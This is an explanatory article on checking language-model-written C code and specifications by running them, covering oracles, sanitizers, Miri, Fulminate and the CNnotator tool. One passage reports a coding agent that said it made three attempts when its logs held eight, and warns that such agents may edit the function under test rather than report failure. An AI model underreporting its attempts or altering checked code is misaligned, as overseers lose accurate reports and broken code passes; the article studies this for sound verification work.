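# Checking specifications and code written by language models by running them

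## What it means to check a model's claim by running it

Execution-based checking means judging a program, or a statement about one, by compiling and running code and observing what happens. Programmers have long tested their own work this way. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, now write a great deal of code, along with descriptions of what code should do, bug reports and mathematical statements about code, all of which need checking. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes model-written code as plausible by construction but not correct by construction: it looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, so its errors are harder to spot than those in hand-written code.

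The outcome of a run does not depend on how plausible the model's text looks. *CNnotator* (Byrnes and Dodds, 2026) describes this approach as guess-and-check, in which a model guesses and a trustworthy tool checks, so nobody needs to trust the model. How much the check can establish depends on the kind of claim the model has made, as a C function of a few lines can show.

### A function and four things a model might write about it

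The function below adds up the first `n` elements of an array of integers.

```c
int sum(int *a, int n) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        s += a[i];
    return s;
}
```

C numbers array elements from 0, so the last of `n` elements is `a[n-1]`. The function receives only the array's address, so it relies on the caller for the length `n`. A common mistake is to write `i <= n` instead of `i < n` in the loop condition. The loop then runs once too often and reads `a[n]`, which may lie beyond the end of the array. *Arrays and loops*, a REMS tutorial for CN, has the same mistake in a function that looks for the largest element. CN tests C functions against specifications written in comments, and it stops on this one with the error that the memory being read is "not owned".

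Either version of `sum` is something a model might return when asked for code. Asked what the code should do, it might write a specification, a precise statement of what a program requires of its inputs and guarantees about its results. The precondition is the part that must hold before the call, and the postcondition is the part that must hold when the function returns. For `sum` they could read:

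- Precondition: `n` is at least 0, `a` points to at least `n` readable integers, and every running total along the way fits in an `int`.
- Postcondition: the function returns `a[0] + ... + a[n-1]` and leaves the array unchanged.

The clause about running totals is necessary because the final total can fit in an `int` even when an earlier one does not. For example, if the numbers are the largest `int`, 1 and −1, in that order, all three add up to a number that fits, but the sum of the first two does not. In C, signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour, an operation to which the language standard gives no meaning. Reading past the end of an array is also undefined behaviour. The standard's list, which CMU SEI's *Undefined Behavior* reproduces, includes any array subscript that is out of range.

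A model reviewing the faulty version might instead write a bug report that `sum` reads past the end of its array when a program calls it with the three-element array {4, 5, 6} and `n = 3`. This call is a proof-of-concept input, meant to show that the bug is real.

The fourth possible output is a formal theorem, for a proof checker to accept or reject. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen*, a tutorial for the proof checker Lean, states one about a summing function named `mySum`:

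```lean
theorem mySum_correct (l : Array Nat) : mySum l = l.sum
```

In words, the theorem is that `mySum` returns the sum of `l` for every array `l` of natural numbers, and the tutorial proves it. But Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, so the sum can't overflow, and the loop takes the elements one by one without computing an index, so it can't read `a[n]`. The theorem is therefore true but establishes nothing about the C function. Software Foundations' *Introduction to Verifiable C* does prove a theorem about C code, for a function almost identical to `sum`, with a precondition and postcondition much like those above. The array elements there are unsigned integers, and C defines what happens when those overflow. A total that is too large wraps around, modulo 2³² on the usual machines. The postcondition therefore guarantees only the wrapped total, and a caller who wants the true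 total must prove separately that it fits.

### From a run to a verdict

Running `sum` takes some surrounding code. A test harness builds the program, supplies its inputs and records the outcome, and a very small one might contain this:

```c
int a[3] = {4, 5, 6};
assert(sum(a, 3) == 15);
```

The comparison with 15 is the oracle, which is whatever decides whether a run was correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a language model helps to supply the oracle, and sorted them by what justifies the verdict. Just over half use no specification. For `sum`, the 15 might come from the postcondition or from a second summing function written independently. A crash can serve as an oracle without any expected value. The weakest oracle for finding an existing bug is the code's own past behaviour. If the faulty version runs on memory holding 4, 5, 6,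 7 with `n = 3`, and someone saves its answer, 22, as the expected result, the test will pass as long as the bug remains.

A check can miss a real error, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting an error that doesn't exist. The faulty loop, run on the three-element array above, reads whatever follows the array in memory. The C standard "imposes no requirements" on what happens then, as quoted in Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*. If the next four bytes happen to be zero, the function will probably return 15 and the assertion will pass, so the check misses the error. A sanitizer, which adds memory checks to a program as it compiles, can report the read itself. An oracle that expects 16 would raise a false alarm against the correct function.

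A test can raise a false alarm if its oracle or harness is wrong, and here a model may have written both. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* holds that tests can miss bugs but cannot raise false alarms, while automatic provers do the reverse. That is a fair summary only if the tests are written with care. For example, a harness that allocates an array of two integers and passes `n = 3` makes the correct `sum` read out of bounds. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model write programs to reproduce suspected bugs, and they discount any fault that occurs while the harness is still setting up. This rule would not exclude the false alarm from the short array, because that fault occurs inside `sum`. They acknowledge more generally that a captured fault does not by itself establish that the real system permits the calls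 leading up to it.

The harness should also record each attempt itself and leave the code under test unchanged. Byrnes and Dodds rebuilt their tool on Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files directly. In one case the agent reported three attempts, but the logs contained eight. The agent later said it had left out the ones it considered unimportant. Byrnes and Dodds also warn that such an agent may modify the function under test instead of reporting failure.

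### What one run can settle

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P{Q}R: if the assertion P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes, provided that it does finish. Written out for a function *f* with precondition *P* and postcondition *Q*, the claim that *f* meets its specification is

for every input *x*: if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

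A postcondition has to hold only if the precondition does. Calling `sum` with a null pointer and `n = 3` will normally crash the program, but the precondition excludes that input, so the crash is no evidence against the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026), a method for assessing model-written specifications of Java methods, applies this rule in every check of a postcondition, since a correct postcondition would otherwise lose marks on inputs that the precondition excludes.

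A single input that satisfies *P* and violates *Q* is enough to show that the claim is false. In the CN tutorial, a maximum-finding function fails again after its loop bound is fixed, and the tool prints the input that caused the failure, the array {18, 0, 17}. The loop starts at the second element and compares it with an initial maximum of 0, so the function returns 17.

Passing runs do not prove a claim in the same way, because each covers only its own input. Dijkstra, known for the remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, calculated in *Notes on Structured Programming* how long it would take to test a circuit on every input. The circuit, in a machine at his university, multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. For `sum`, there are 2⁹⁶ (about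 8 × 10²⁸) possible arrays of just three 32-bit integers, and CN tries a hundred generated inputs by default.

The proverb has exceptions, and the newsletter essay lists some of them. One can test every input when there are few enough, or prove that a program is either right for all inputs in a class or wrong for all of them, and then test one. The second method partly applies to `sum`. Which elements the loop reads depends on `n`, not on the values in the array, so a single run on an array of length three, with every memory access checked, shows whether `sum` reads out of bounds for any permitted array of that length, but not for arrays of length four. Extending the result from one array to the others requires reading the code. Dijkstra likewise concluded that testing a mechanism as a black box cannot establish its correctness, so one has to take its structure into account.

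A bug report, by contrast, claims that some permitted input causes an error, so one run that reaches the error confirms it. Clean runs on other inputs do not refute it, however many there are. A clean run on the input that the report names is evidence against it if the harness could have detected the error, though the function may still fail elsewhere. The run also has to reach the fault. According to Svoboda, the C committee's study group on undefined behaviour holds that a program is erroneous only once it enters an undefined state, so the possibility of a bad input is not enough. Given `n = 3` and a pointer into a block of ten initialised integers, the faulty `sum` causes no memory error, because the fourth element it reads is legal, but it returns the wrong total.

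Whether a failing trace shows a bug depends largely on which inputs are permitted. Sun and colleagues discuss a helper function that reads four bytes from an address without checking that all four are readable. Their system first proposes the precondition that the address is not null. The checker then finds a non-null address with fewer than four readable bytes, and the read goes out of bounds. The trace is genuine, but no caller in the program can produce it, so the system strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes and does not report a bug. If outside callers can also use the function, whether the same trace is a security defect depends on what its developers meant to guarantee those callers.

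A theorem such as `mySum_correct` has the same form as a specification, so running `mySum` could refute it but not prove it. A proof checker instead goes through a proof step by step. One successful check is enough, because the claim that a valid proof exists needs only one example. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark in Lean, keeps these two kinds of evidence separate. It runs generated code on unit tests, but checks generated proofs with the Lean compiler and rejects any that contain placeholders for missing steps.

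### Agreement with the program and agreement with intent

So far the specification has been the standard for judging the program. When a model wrote the specification, the specification itself may be wrong. Suppose the off-by-one error can occur in the loop, the postcondition, or both, and the harness calls the function with `n = 3` on readable memory holding 4, 5, 6, 7.

| | Postcondition: total of `a[0]` to `a[n-1]`, here 15 | Postcondition: total of `a[0]` to `a[n]`, here 22 |
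|---|---|---|
| Loop with `i < n`, returns 15 | pass | fail |
| Loop with `i <= n`, returns 22 | fail | pass |

Only the top left cell serves someone who wanted the first three numbers added up. The bottom right cell also passes, and would pass on every input with an extra element to read. In the two failing cells, the harness reports a mismatch between 15 and 22, which doesn't show whether the program or the specification is wrong. A run tests whether the program and specification agree on the input tried. It doesn't test whether the specification states what people wanted unless the expected value comes from someone who knows what they wanted.

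The bottom right cell is easy to reach by accident. Sun and colleagues point out that a contract inferred from a function's body alone can record an implementation error as intended behaviour, so their system also looks at how callers use the function. A precondition can also hide an implementation error. Byrnes and Dodds note that an annotation requiring twice as much memory as the function needs would still pass its tests. With such a precondition, the faulty `sum` would stay within permitted memory for every `n` above zero.

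A verifier can accept code against a wrong specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) shows several postconditions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for one method in different attempts, some too weak and some too strong. The verifier for Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, accepted the method body against all of them, and test cases were needed to expose the wrong ones.

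Hoare wrote that what matters most about a program is whether it does what its user intended, and that proof is useful only if somebody describes those intentions rigorously. Ordinary requests seldom do. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one 2 or dropping both. A program can perfectly match a specification of either reading, and in Lahiri's view only the user can judge whether the specification is correct. Even "add up this array" doesn't say what should happen when the total is too large for an `int`. The precondition given earlier rules out such totals, but a person adding up invoices may have wanted an error message or a wider type.

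Two other ways of checking a model's output don't involve running it. In self-critique, the model evaluates its own output, often using only what it learned in training. A reference-based metric, such as BLEU, scores how closely the output resembles a known good answer. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers most often evaluate model-written oracles by this kind of resemblance rather than by whether they catch deliberately planted faults.

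## How compilers, sanitizers and other runtime checkers detect errors

A C program must compile before it can run, so compiling is an easy first check of model-written code. The compiler rejects code that breaks C's grammar, uses an undeclared variable or adds a number to a structure. But both versions of `sum` compile, because the type `int *` does not include the array's length and `i <= n` is a valid comparison.

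Rust is a newer language for the same low-level work as C, but its type system guarantees much more. *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) explains that it ensures memory safety and thread safety in ordinary Rust code. A faulty loop bound still compiles, but Rust arrays store their lengths, so the program checks each index as it runs and stops instead of reading past the end. To save time in a busy loop, a programmer can mark code as `unsafe` and promise the compiler that every index is in range. If the promise is false, the behaviour is undefined, as in C. Successful compilation doesn't show that the total is right in either language.

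Running a compiled program does not reliably expose undefined behaviour, because compilers assume it never happens and optimise accordingly. Jung and colleagues give a Rust program that takes an 8-bit integer from uninitialised memory and asserts that it is less than, equal to or greater than zero. The assertion fails when the program is compiled with version 1.88 of the Rust compiler with optimisation on. Moving the program's print statement up one line makes the failure disappear.

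### How AddressSanitizer checks a memory access

Sanitizers add the checks that C leaves out. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) introduced the most popular one. With it, the compiler inserts a check before each read and write of memory, and a library replaces `malloc` and `free`, the C functions that allocate and release memory.

The checks read a record called shadow memory, which takes up one-eighth of the program's address space. Each shadow byte describes a group of eight ordinary bytes. Because `malloc` normally returns addresses divisible by eight, an object starts at the beginning of a group, and the usable bytes in each group come first. A shadow byte of 0 means that all eight bytes are usable, a value *n* from 1 to 7 means that only the first *n* are, and a negative value means that none are. Different negative values mark different kinds of forbidden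 memory, so the tool can report whether an error was an overflow or a use of freed memory.

The address of the shadow byte is

(address >> 3) + offset

where `>> 3` shifts the address right by three bits, which divides it by eight and drops the remainder, and the offset is a constant for each platform. For an access of one, two or four bytes, the inserted check amounts to this:

```c
k = *shadow_address;
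if (k != 0 && (address & 7) + size > k)
    report_error(address);
```

The expression `address & 7` gives the remainder that the shift dropped, which is the position of the access within its group. An eight-byte access needs the whole group, so its check only tests whether `k` is 0.

AddressSanitizer also surrounds every object with redzones, strips of memory that the program must not access. The replacement `malloc` allocates extra space for them, and the compiler adds them around global variables and local variables such as the array in the small harness for `sum`.

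That array holds three four-byte integers, 12 bytes in all. If it starts at an address divisible by eight, its first group has a shadow byte of 0. The second group contains the last element and four bytes that do not belong to the array, so its shadow byte is 4. The faulty loop makes four reads:

| Read | Offset in bytes | Shadow byte | (offset mod 8) + 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a[0]` | 0 | 0 | not needed | allowed |
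| `a[1]` | 4 | 0 | not needed | allowed |
| `a[2]` | 8 | 4 | 4 | allowed, since 4 does not exceed 4 |
| `a[3]` | 12 | 4 | 8 | error, since 8 exceeds 4 |

AddressSanitizer checks the address before the program reads from it, so it reports the error even when the extra bytes are zero and the total would have been correct.

Similarly, the replacement `free` marks the whole block as unusable and puts it in a queue called the quarantine, which keeps `malloc` from reusing it soon. The quarantine holds up to 256 MB by default. If a program frees an array and then passes it to `sum`, the shadow byte for `a[0]` is negative, so reading `a[0]` triggers a report.

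Serebryany and colleagues measured AddressSanitizer's average slowdown at 73% on a standard set of C and C++ benchmark programs, and memory use rose to 3.4 times the original. They had switched off the quarantine of freed memory and the recording of call histories at each allocation, so the usual settings add somewhat more overhead. LLVM's documentation for the Clang version, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of 2x. That is fast enough for large test suites. In ten months of testing the Chromium browser, the tool found more than 300 previously unknown bugs, including 210 uses of freed heap memory and 73 heap overflows.

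AddressSanitizer rarely raises false alarms. Serebryany and colleagues report none in the finished tool, although they had to remove some during development. In one case, the compiler combined reads of the first and third bytes of a three-byte structure into a single four-byte read. The extra byte was harmless but lay outside the structure, so AddressSanitizer reported it. They fixed this by partly disabling the optimisation. A report is therefore strong evidence that the run made an invalid access, although the error may be in the harness.

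### Bad accesses that land in valid memory

Shadow memory records whether the program may use an address, but not which object a pointer was supposed to reach. AddressSanitizer therefore misses a bad access that lands in valid memory. This can happen inside a single object:

```c
struct order { int prices[3]; int customer; };
```

AddressSanitizer places redzones around the whole structure but not between its fields. If a program calls the faulty `sum` on `prices` with `n = 3`, the function adds the customer number to the total, and AddressSanitizer reports nothing.

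An access can also jump over a redzone into another object. In an example from Serebryany and colleagues, a program allocates 100 bytes, then 1,000 bytes, and writes to position 500 of the smaller block. The write may land in the larger block. The faulty `sum` goes only one element too far, so it cannot jump like this, but a program that miscalculates an index can. Larger redzones catch more of these errors but use more memory. In 2012 the default on the heap was 128 bytes, and enlarging it revealed no further bugs in Chromium. According to *TECH-ASAN* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), heap redzones now range from 16 to 2,048 bytes, depending on the size of the object.

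The quarantine for freed memory also has limited space. Suppose a program frees a 1 MB block, allocates and frees a 256 MB block, and then allocates another 1 MB. The large block pushes the small one out of the quarantine, so the new allocation may reuse the first block's address. If it does, a write through the old pointer changes the new block, and the checker does not report an error.

More rarely, the check itself misses an error because it is designed for four-byte accesses that start at a multiple of four. For example, a four-byte write at offset 6 of an eight-byte array covers bytes 6 to 9, and bytes 8 and 9 are out of bounds. The check reads only the shadow byte for the first group, which is 0, so it allows the write. Serebryany and colleagues knew about this problem, but every fix they considered slowed down ordinary accesses.

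### Overflow, uninitialised values and data races

Some errors involve no invalid address. If `sum` receives the largest `int`, 1 and −1, every read is in bounds, but adding the 1 causes an overflow. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) detects this, along with other errors such as invalid bit shifts, misuse of null pointers and accesses to misaligned addresses. Ruohonen and Sierszecki (2026), in *Undefined Behavior in C and C++*, ran it in a mode that logs a warning and lets the program continue. In that mode, `sum` may still return the expected total despite the overflow, so a harness has to read the log or use the option that stops the program at the first error.

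MemorySanitizer detects the use of uninitialised values. Suppose a caller allocates ten integers, fills in the first three and passes `n = 3`. The faulty `sum` reads the fourth, which is in bounds, so AddressSanitizer reports nothing. But the fourth integer was never initialised, so the total has no defined value. MemorySanitizer can report this when `sum` returns the total or when the harness's assertion branches on it. According to LLVM's *MemorySanitizer*, the tool typically makes a program 3 times slower and doubles its memory use. An optional mode traces an uninitialised value back to its origin and makes the program a further 1.5 to 2 times slower.

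ThreadSanitizer looks for data races, in which two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one writes to it. A data race would occur if one thread called `sum` while another was changing `a[1]` without a lock. The total might then include either the old value or the new one, and a test that happened to get the expected total would pass.

### Optimised code and uninstrumented libraries

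All these tools can check only the code that the compiler gives them. AddressSanitizer adds its checks at the very end of Clang's optimisation stage, so it spends no time on memory accesses that the optimiser has already removed. Sometimes a removed access is the faulty one. If a harness calls the faulty `sum` and ignores the result, the compiler may delete the call because it has no effect. The bad read is then deleted too, and the run reports no error. Using the result makes this deletion less likely.

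Other errors disappear even earlier. The C expression `i = i++` is undefined because it changes `i` twice with no rule about which change comes first. The compiler has to choose an order when it translates the expression. Jung and colleagues point out that such violations may no longer be visible by the time a sanitizer adds its checks.

Programs often use libraries that somebody else compiled without a sanitizer. AddressSanitizer does not check memory accesses inside these libraries, so it can miss errors there. It partly compensates by replacing common C functions, such as the one that copies a block of memory, with versions that check their arguments. However, Cao and colleagues found that in LLVM 20.1, AddressSanitizer still did not replace functions for strings of wide characters, which programs use for text in many languages. Their own variant replaces these functions too, and it missed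 56 fewer errors than the original on a standard suite of faulty programs.

MemorySanitizer can raise false alarms when a program uses an uninstrumented library. If such a library fills an array, MemorySanitizer does not record the writes, so a correct call to `sum` on that array may look like a use of uninitialised values. LLVM therefore requires the entire program, including its libraries, to be instrumented, though MemorySanitizer includes replacements for more than 70 common C library functions.

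### Undefined behaviour that seems harmless

A program can run into undefined behaviour and still do exactly what its user wants. Ruohonen and Sierszecki looked at how often UBSan reports undefined behaviour on an ordinary desktop computer. In May 2026 they compiled a Linux system with GCC's version of UBSan and did 59 simple tasks, such as logging in, calculating 2 + 2 and watching a YouTube video. At least one warning appeared in 36 of the tasks. Counting each line of source code once, they collected 10,914 warnings from 32 programs and libraries.

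About 98% of the warnings came from a single library in Mesa, the software that draws graphics on many Linux systems. Most of them concerned virtual table pointers, which C++ objects use to find the right version of a function. This concentration suggests a few common causes rather than thousands of independent mistakes. Signed overflow, the error that can occur in `sum`, was rare. Ruohonen and Sierszecki had to leave out Firefox and LibreOffice, which would not compile with UBSan. They also did not check which warnings were correct, so the study shows how common the warnings are but not how many of them point to real bugs.

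They count "harmless" undefined behaviour as a kind of false positive, but whether it is one depends on the claim being tested. One of their examples is a text editor that left-shifts −32, which is undefined in C. If the claim is that the program performed an undefined operation, UBSan's report is correct even if the editor works well. It would be a false alarm only if the operation were actually defined, which can happen because sanitizers have bugs too. But the warning alone is little evidence for a model-generated claim that the shift corrupts a user's file, because the compiler may have produced the instruction the programmer expected.

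Such a warning is still a good reason to change newly written code, because another compiler version could treat the same line differently, and some undefined behaviour has different effects on different processors. For a bug report, the harness should check for the specific error the report describes. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a model's proof-of-concept input as successful only if it triggers the expected type of sanitizer report at the expected place in the code.

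### Miri: tracking where pointers come from

Jung and colleagues argue that no current sanitizer can rule out every kind of undefined behaviour, even for a single run. One reason is that compilation discards some of the necessary information. Their tool for Rust, Miri, interprets an intermediate form of the program step by step instead of compiling it to machine code. This is slower but lets Miri keep extra information about every pointer and every byte.

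Miri records which allocation each pointer came from, a property called provenance. Jung and colleagues show why this matters with a program that has two variables, `x` and `y`. The program takes a pointer to `y` and adds the distance between the two variables, so the pointer holds the address of `x`. It then writes 2 through this pointer, reads `x` and asserts that the value is 2. In an optimised build the assertion fails, because the compiler assumes that a pointer derived from `y` cannot change `x`. A check that tests only whether the address is valid would find nothing wrong, but Miri reports that the pointer has left the bounds of `y`. It would catch a jump over a redzone for the same reason.

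Rust's *Miri* detects uses of uninitialised data, misaligned accesses, data races and values that are invalid for their type, such as a `bool` that is neither 0 nor 1, according to the project's description. Jung and colleagues say that Miri can find all "de-facto" undefined behaviour in deterministic Rust programs, those that can execute in only one way. When they tried it on more than 100,000 Rust libraries, it could run over 70% of the tests. It has also found dozens of bugs in Rust libraries, including the standard library.

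Multithreaded programs are harder to check because each run follows only one of many possible orders of events. Miri can rerun a program with different random choices. It found a data race in about 90% of executions of one small example, but an error caused by the reordering of memory operations in only about 25% of executions of another. *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (2025) adds that there may always be executions Miri has not tried. A pass also applies only to the current compiler, and the same program might have undefined behaviour in the future.

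### Compiling a specification into checks

Sanitizers and Miri check whether a running program follows the rules of its programming language. They would report nothing about a version of `sum` that starts at `a[1]`, stays in bounds and returns 11 instead of 15 for {4, 5, 6}. Catching that error requires a specification of what the function should return. Runtime assertion checking turns a written specification into code that tests the precondition when a function starts and the postcondition when it returns.

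The idea of translating specifications into executable code dates back at least to the 1970s. A modern example for C is E-ACSL, part of the Frama-C analysis tools, which translates specifications in first-order logic into C code. *Fulminate* (Banerjee, Memarian and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool for CN. The paper acknowledges that E-ACSL is more mature, but E-ACSL's logic makes it hard to describe which function may use which memory at a given moment. CN uses separation logic, in which a specification can state that a function owns certain memory and may therefore read and write it.

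Separation logic looks expensive to test. The formula *P* ∗ *Q* holds if there is some way to split the memory into two parts so that *P* holds for one and *Q* for the other. With *m* memory locations there are 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible splits. CN avoids this search by restricting what a specification can contain. Each claim of ownership must name an address that the program can calculate from values it already has, alternatives must take the form of if-then-else, and a statement about all elements in a range must give the limits of the range. The memory part of the precondition for `sum` could look like this:

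```c
/*@ requires take A = each (i32 i; 0i32 <= i && i < n)
                      { Owned<int>(array_shift<int>(a, i)) }; @*/
```

The caller must give `sum` ownership of `a[0]` to `a[n-1]`, and `A` stands for their contents. Fulminate translates `each` into a C loop. Further clauses could limit the running totals and state the expected result.

Fulminate tracks ownership by recording, for every byte, the depth of the owning function in the chain of calls. Suppose `main`, at depth 1, has ten initialised integers and calls the faulty `sum`, at depth 2, with `n = 3`. When the call starts, Fulminate checks that the first three integers belong to depth 1 and changes their recorded depth to 2. Before every read inside `sum`, it checks that the bytes belong to depth 2. The fourth integer still belongs to depth 1, so Fulminate reports an error when the loop reaches it. AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer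 would both accept this read because the memory is valid and initialised. When a correct `sum` returns, its postcondition passes ownership of the three integers back to `main`. The same ownership record would protect the customer number in the earlier structure.

A failed check can also reveal a mistake in the specification. Banerjee and colleagues describe a queue whose specification used a function that was meant to append an element to a list but, because of a copy-and-paste error, always returned an empty list. When the program added a number to the queue and tried to remove it, Fulminate reported that the queue was empty. A debugger showed that the real queue still contained the number, so the specification was wrong.

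Fulminate was also tested on a memory allocator from pKVM, Google's software for isolating virtual machines on Android. The allocator has 320 lines of C and 702 lines of CN specification. With a step removed from the code that merges neighbouring free blocks, a test with two allocations and two releases exposed the error in 0.37 seconds, after about half a minute of preparation. Larger data can make the checks slow and memory-intensive. For a stack of 1,024 elements, they added 2.7 seconds to a run of 0.2 seconds and used about 860 MB of extra memory, partly because Fulminate never frees the memory its checks use.

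Fulminate does not yet support programs with several threads or distinguish initialised from uninitialised memory. It also checks only the properties written in the specification. If the specification for `sum` leaves out the clause about running totals, Fulminate has no separate check for overflow, so UBSan is still useful. Economou, Memarian and colleagues (2026) use the same CN specifications of part of a production hypervisor for runtime checks, generated tests and machine-checked proofs. In Byrnes and Dodds's work, a language model writes the CN specification, and Fulminate checks it as the program runs.

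## Running a generated specification against its program

Byrnes and Dodds built CNnotator, which has a language model propose specifications of a program's memory use and then tests them against the program. Translating old C code into Rust requires knowing which memory each function reads, writes and frees, but C code does not state this explicitly. CNnotator does not try to specify what a function should compute, which Byrnes and Dodds consider more subjective.

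A memory specification for `sum` could look like this:

```c
int sum(int *a, int n)
/*@ requires take A = each (i32 i; 0i32 <= i && i < n)
                      { RW<int>(array_shift<int>(a, i)) };
    ensures take A_post = each (i32 i; 0i32 <= i && i < n)
                          { RW<int>(array_shift<int>(a, i)) }; @*/
```

The `requires` clause is the one shown earlier, with CN's newer name `RW` in place of `Owned`. The `ensures` clause returns ownership of the same elements to the caller. If `n` is zero or negative, the range is empty, which is fine because the loop reads nothing. Adding the line `A == A_post`, a form used in the REMS tutorial, would also require the array to stay unchanged. The specification does not constrain the total, so a version of `sum` that always returns 0 would satisfy it.

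### From a proposal to a hundred tests

CNnotator first merges all the C files in a project to give the model the dependencies between functions, then processes the functions one at a time. Each prompt contains the whole program, the function to annotate and a guide to CN of about 400 lines, because the models lack knowledge of CN's syntax. The model first checks whether the function is inherently unsafe, for example because it frees the same memory twice. If so, CNnotator records the model's explanation and moves to the next function. Otherwise the model proposes a specification, and an ordinary Python script inserts it without changing the C code.

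Testing the proposal requires inputs that satisfy its precondition. A random address would almost never point to `n` readable integers, so the test has to put them in memory first. *Bennet* (Aamer and Pierce, 2025) describes a tool that derives a generator of random inputs from the precondition. For `sum`, it might choose `n = 3`, allocate 12 bytes, fill them with three random integers and pass their address as `a`. Fulminate then checks every memory access and the postcondition while the function runs. A specification passes if the function runs on 100 valid inputs without an error.

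If the model mistakenly writes `i < n - 1` in both clauses, then with `n = 3` Bennet gives `sum` only two elements, and the correct function fails when it reads `a[2]`, which it does not own. CNnotator sends this error back to the model, with a hint if the error is a common one, and asks for a better specification. It allows up to six rounds. Byrnes and Dodds found that after that, the models repeated earlier ideas or made changes that did not help. For syntax errors, CNnotator instead repeats the original prompt up to two more times, because CN's message is often just "unexpected character", which gives the model little information.

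If all the rounds fail, the model may have missed a valid specification, the function may use memory safely but in a way that CN cannot express, or the function may contain a bug. The faulty `sum`, for example, fails the specification above whenever `n` is at least 0, because it reads `a[n]`.

### Results on short functions

Byrnes and Dodds tested CNnotator on 31 functions, most of them under 50 lines. They took 14 from CN's own examples and had Claude Sonnet and o3 write 17 harder ones. One of the simpler functions sets each of the first `n` elements of an array to 7, so it needs the same range of memory as `sum`. Another multiplies each element by a global variable, and its loop ends at a named constant, `ARRAY_SIZE`. CN specifications cannot use such names, so the model has to find the value, 5, at the top of the file. It also has to include ownership of the global variable in the specification.

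| Model | Passed at first attempt | Passed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | 30 of 31 (96.8%) |
| o4-mini | 23 of 31 (74.2%) | 26 of 31 (83.9%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 of 31 (74.2%) | 24 of 31 (77.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 20 of 31 (64.5%) | 22 of 31 (71.0%) |
| o3-mini | 19 of 31 (61.3%) | 20 of 31 (64.5%) |

Feedback from failed tests helped each model succeed on only one to three more functions. The first attempt can take more than one prompt, since it includes the repeated prompts after syntax errors. *Escaping Isla Nublar*, an August 2025 Galois blog post by Byrnes, gives the same figures for o3 with a limit of three attempts, so the later rounds apparently added nothing for that model.

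A specification can pass 100 tests and still be false for some other input. To look for such errors, Byrnes and Dodds inspected every passing specification from o3, and those from the other models for the harder functions. They found no false ones. This is better evidence than the pass rate, because a person reading the code is not limited to the inputs Bennet tested. But the functions are few and short. The guide in the prompt also comes from the same tutorial as 14 of the functions, so the model may have seen code similar to some of them, and o3 helped write some of the other functions.

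Three other functions contained deliberate errors, such as using memory after freeing it. All the models recognised the errors at once and declined to annotate the functions. But that step relies on the model's judgment alone, and Byrnes and Dodds expect subtler bugs, such as out-of-bounds accesses, to be harder to spot.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and o3 from April 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to current models. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would reveal little, since o3 left room for improvement on only one function. More demanding code would be a better test. The 31 functions do not include conversions between pointer types or complex pointer arithmetic, and CN does not support unions (C types whose members share the same memory) or many standard library functions.

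Bennet may also be less effective on more demanding code. In *Code-Specify-Test-Debug-Prove*, Aamer, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) collected 24 realistic mistakes in CN specifications of the pKVM memory allocator. Bennet found three of them. For the other functions, it could not generate a single valid input. Their preconditions describe a linked list of memory blocks whose addresses and sizes all have to fit together. Bennet chooses values at random and backtracks when a choice breaks a constraint, which works well for `sum`, where almost any small `n` is valid, but not for preconditions that rule out nearly every choice.

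Aamer and colleagues therefore built a second generator, Darcy. It passes the constraints to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions. Darcy found 15 of the 24 mistakes with its default settings and reliably found five more when it could use arrays of up to 4,096 elements. It was slower than Bennet on simpler programs. With either tool, a harness should count the valid inputs that reached the function and not report a pass if there were none.

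Both generators test one function at a time. *Model-free Stateful Random Testing* (Chou, 2025) notes that Bennet therefore misses bugs that arise only when several calls interact, such as when one function adds to a queue and another removes from it. Chou's tool generates sequences of calls and found such bugs, though it was less effective than Bennet on some other programs. `sum` keeps no data between calls, so testing it alone does not miss bugs of this kind.

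### Why CNnotator tests instead of proving

CN can also try to prove that a function meets its specification for every permitted input. Byrnes and Dodds did not use this feature, because the model would have had to write more than a precondition and postcondition. The REMS project's *Arrays and loops, verified* shows the additional annotations needed for a function that sets every element of an array to 0. Its loop needs an invariant, a condition that holds before and after each pass. The invariant must repeat the ownership of the whole array and state that the pointer and the length do not change, even though no line of the code changes them. Inside the loop, a hint called `focus` indicates which element the next line uses.

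`sum` would need the same additions. Its proof would also have to rule out signed overflow, so its precondition would need the clause about running totals that a memory specification leaves out.

A failed proof can also mislead the model. The same tutorial has a function that returns `p[i]` and has a correct specification, but CN rejects it with an out-of-bounds error. Adding a `focus` hint fixes this, but a model that received the error might well change the specification instead. A failing test, in contrast, produces an actual input. For the earlier maximum-finding function, CN printed C code that anyone can rerun, which allocates 12 bytes, stores the three numbers and calls the function.

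The disadvantage of testing is that it covers only the inputs tried. Byrnes's blog post states that code whose annotations CN accepts cannot cause undefined behaviour. A proof would establish that, but CNnotator only runs tests.

Aamer and colleagues recommend using both testing and proof, starting with tests. They wrote 1,846 lines of specification and 735 lines of proof annotations for 913 lines of C in the pKVM allocator. Before and during the proof, testing with Fulminate exposed more than 20 mistakes in the handwritten specifications. Many were simple, such as reversed conditions and off-by-one errors. Fixing these through testing left the proof effort for the harder problems.

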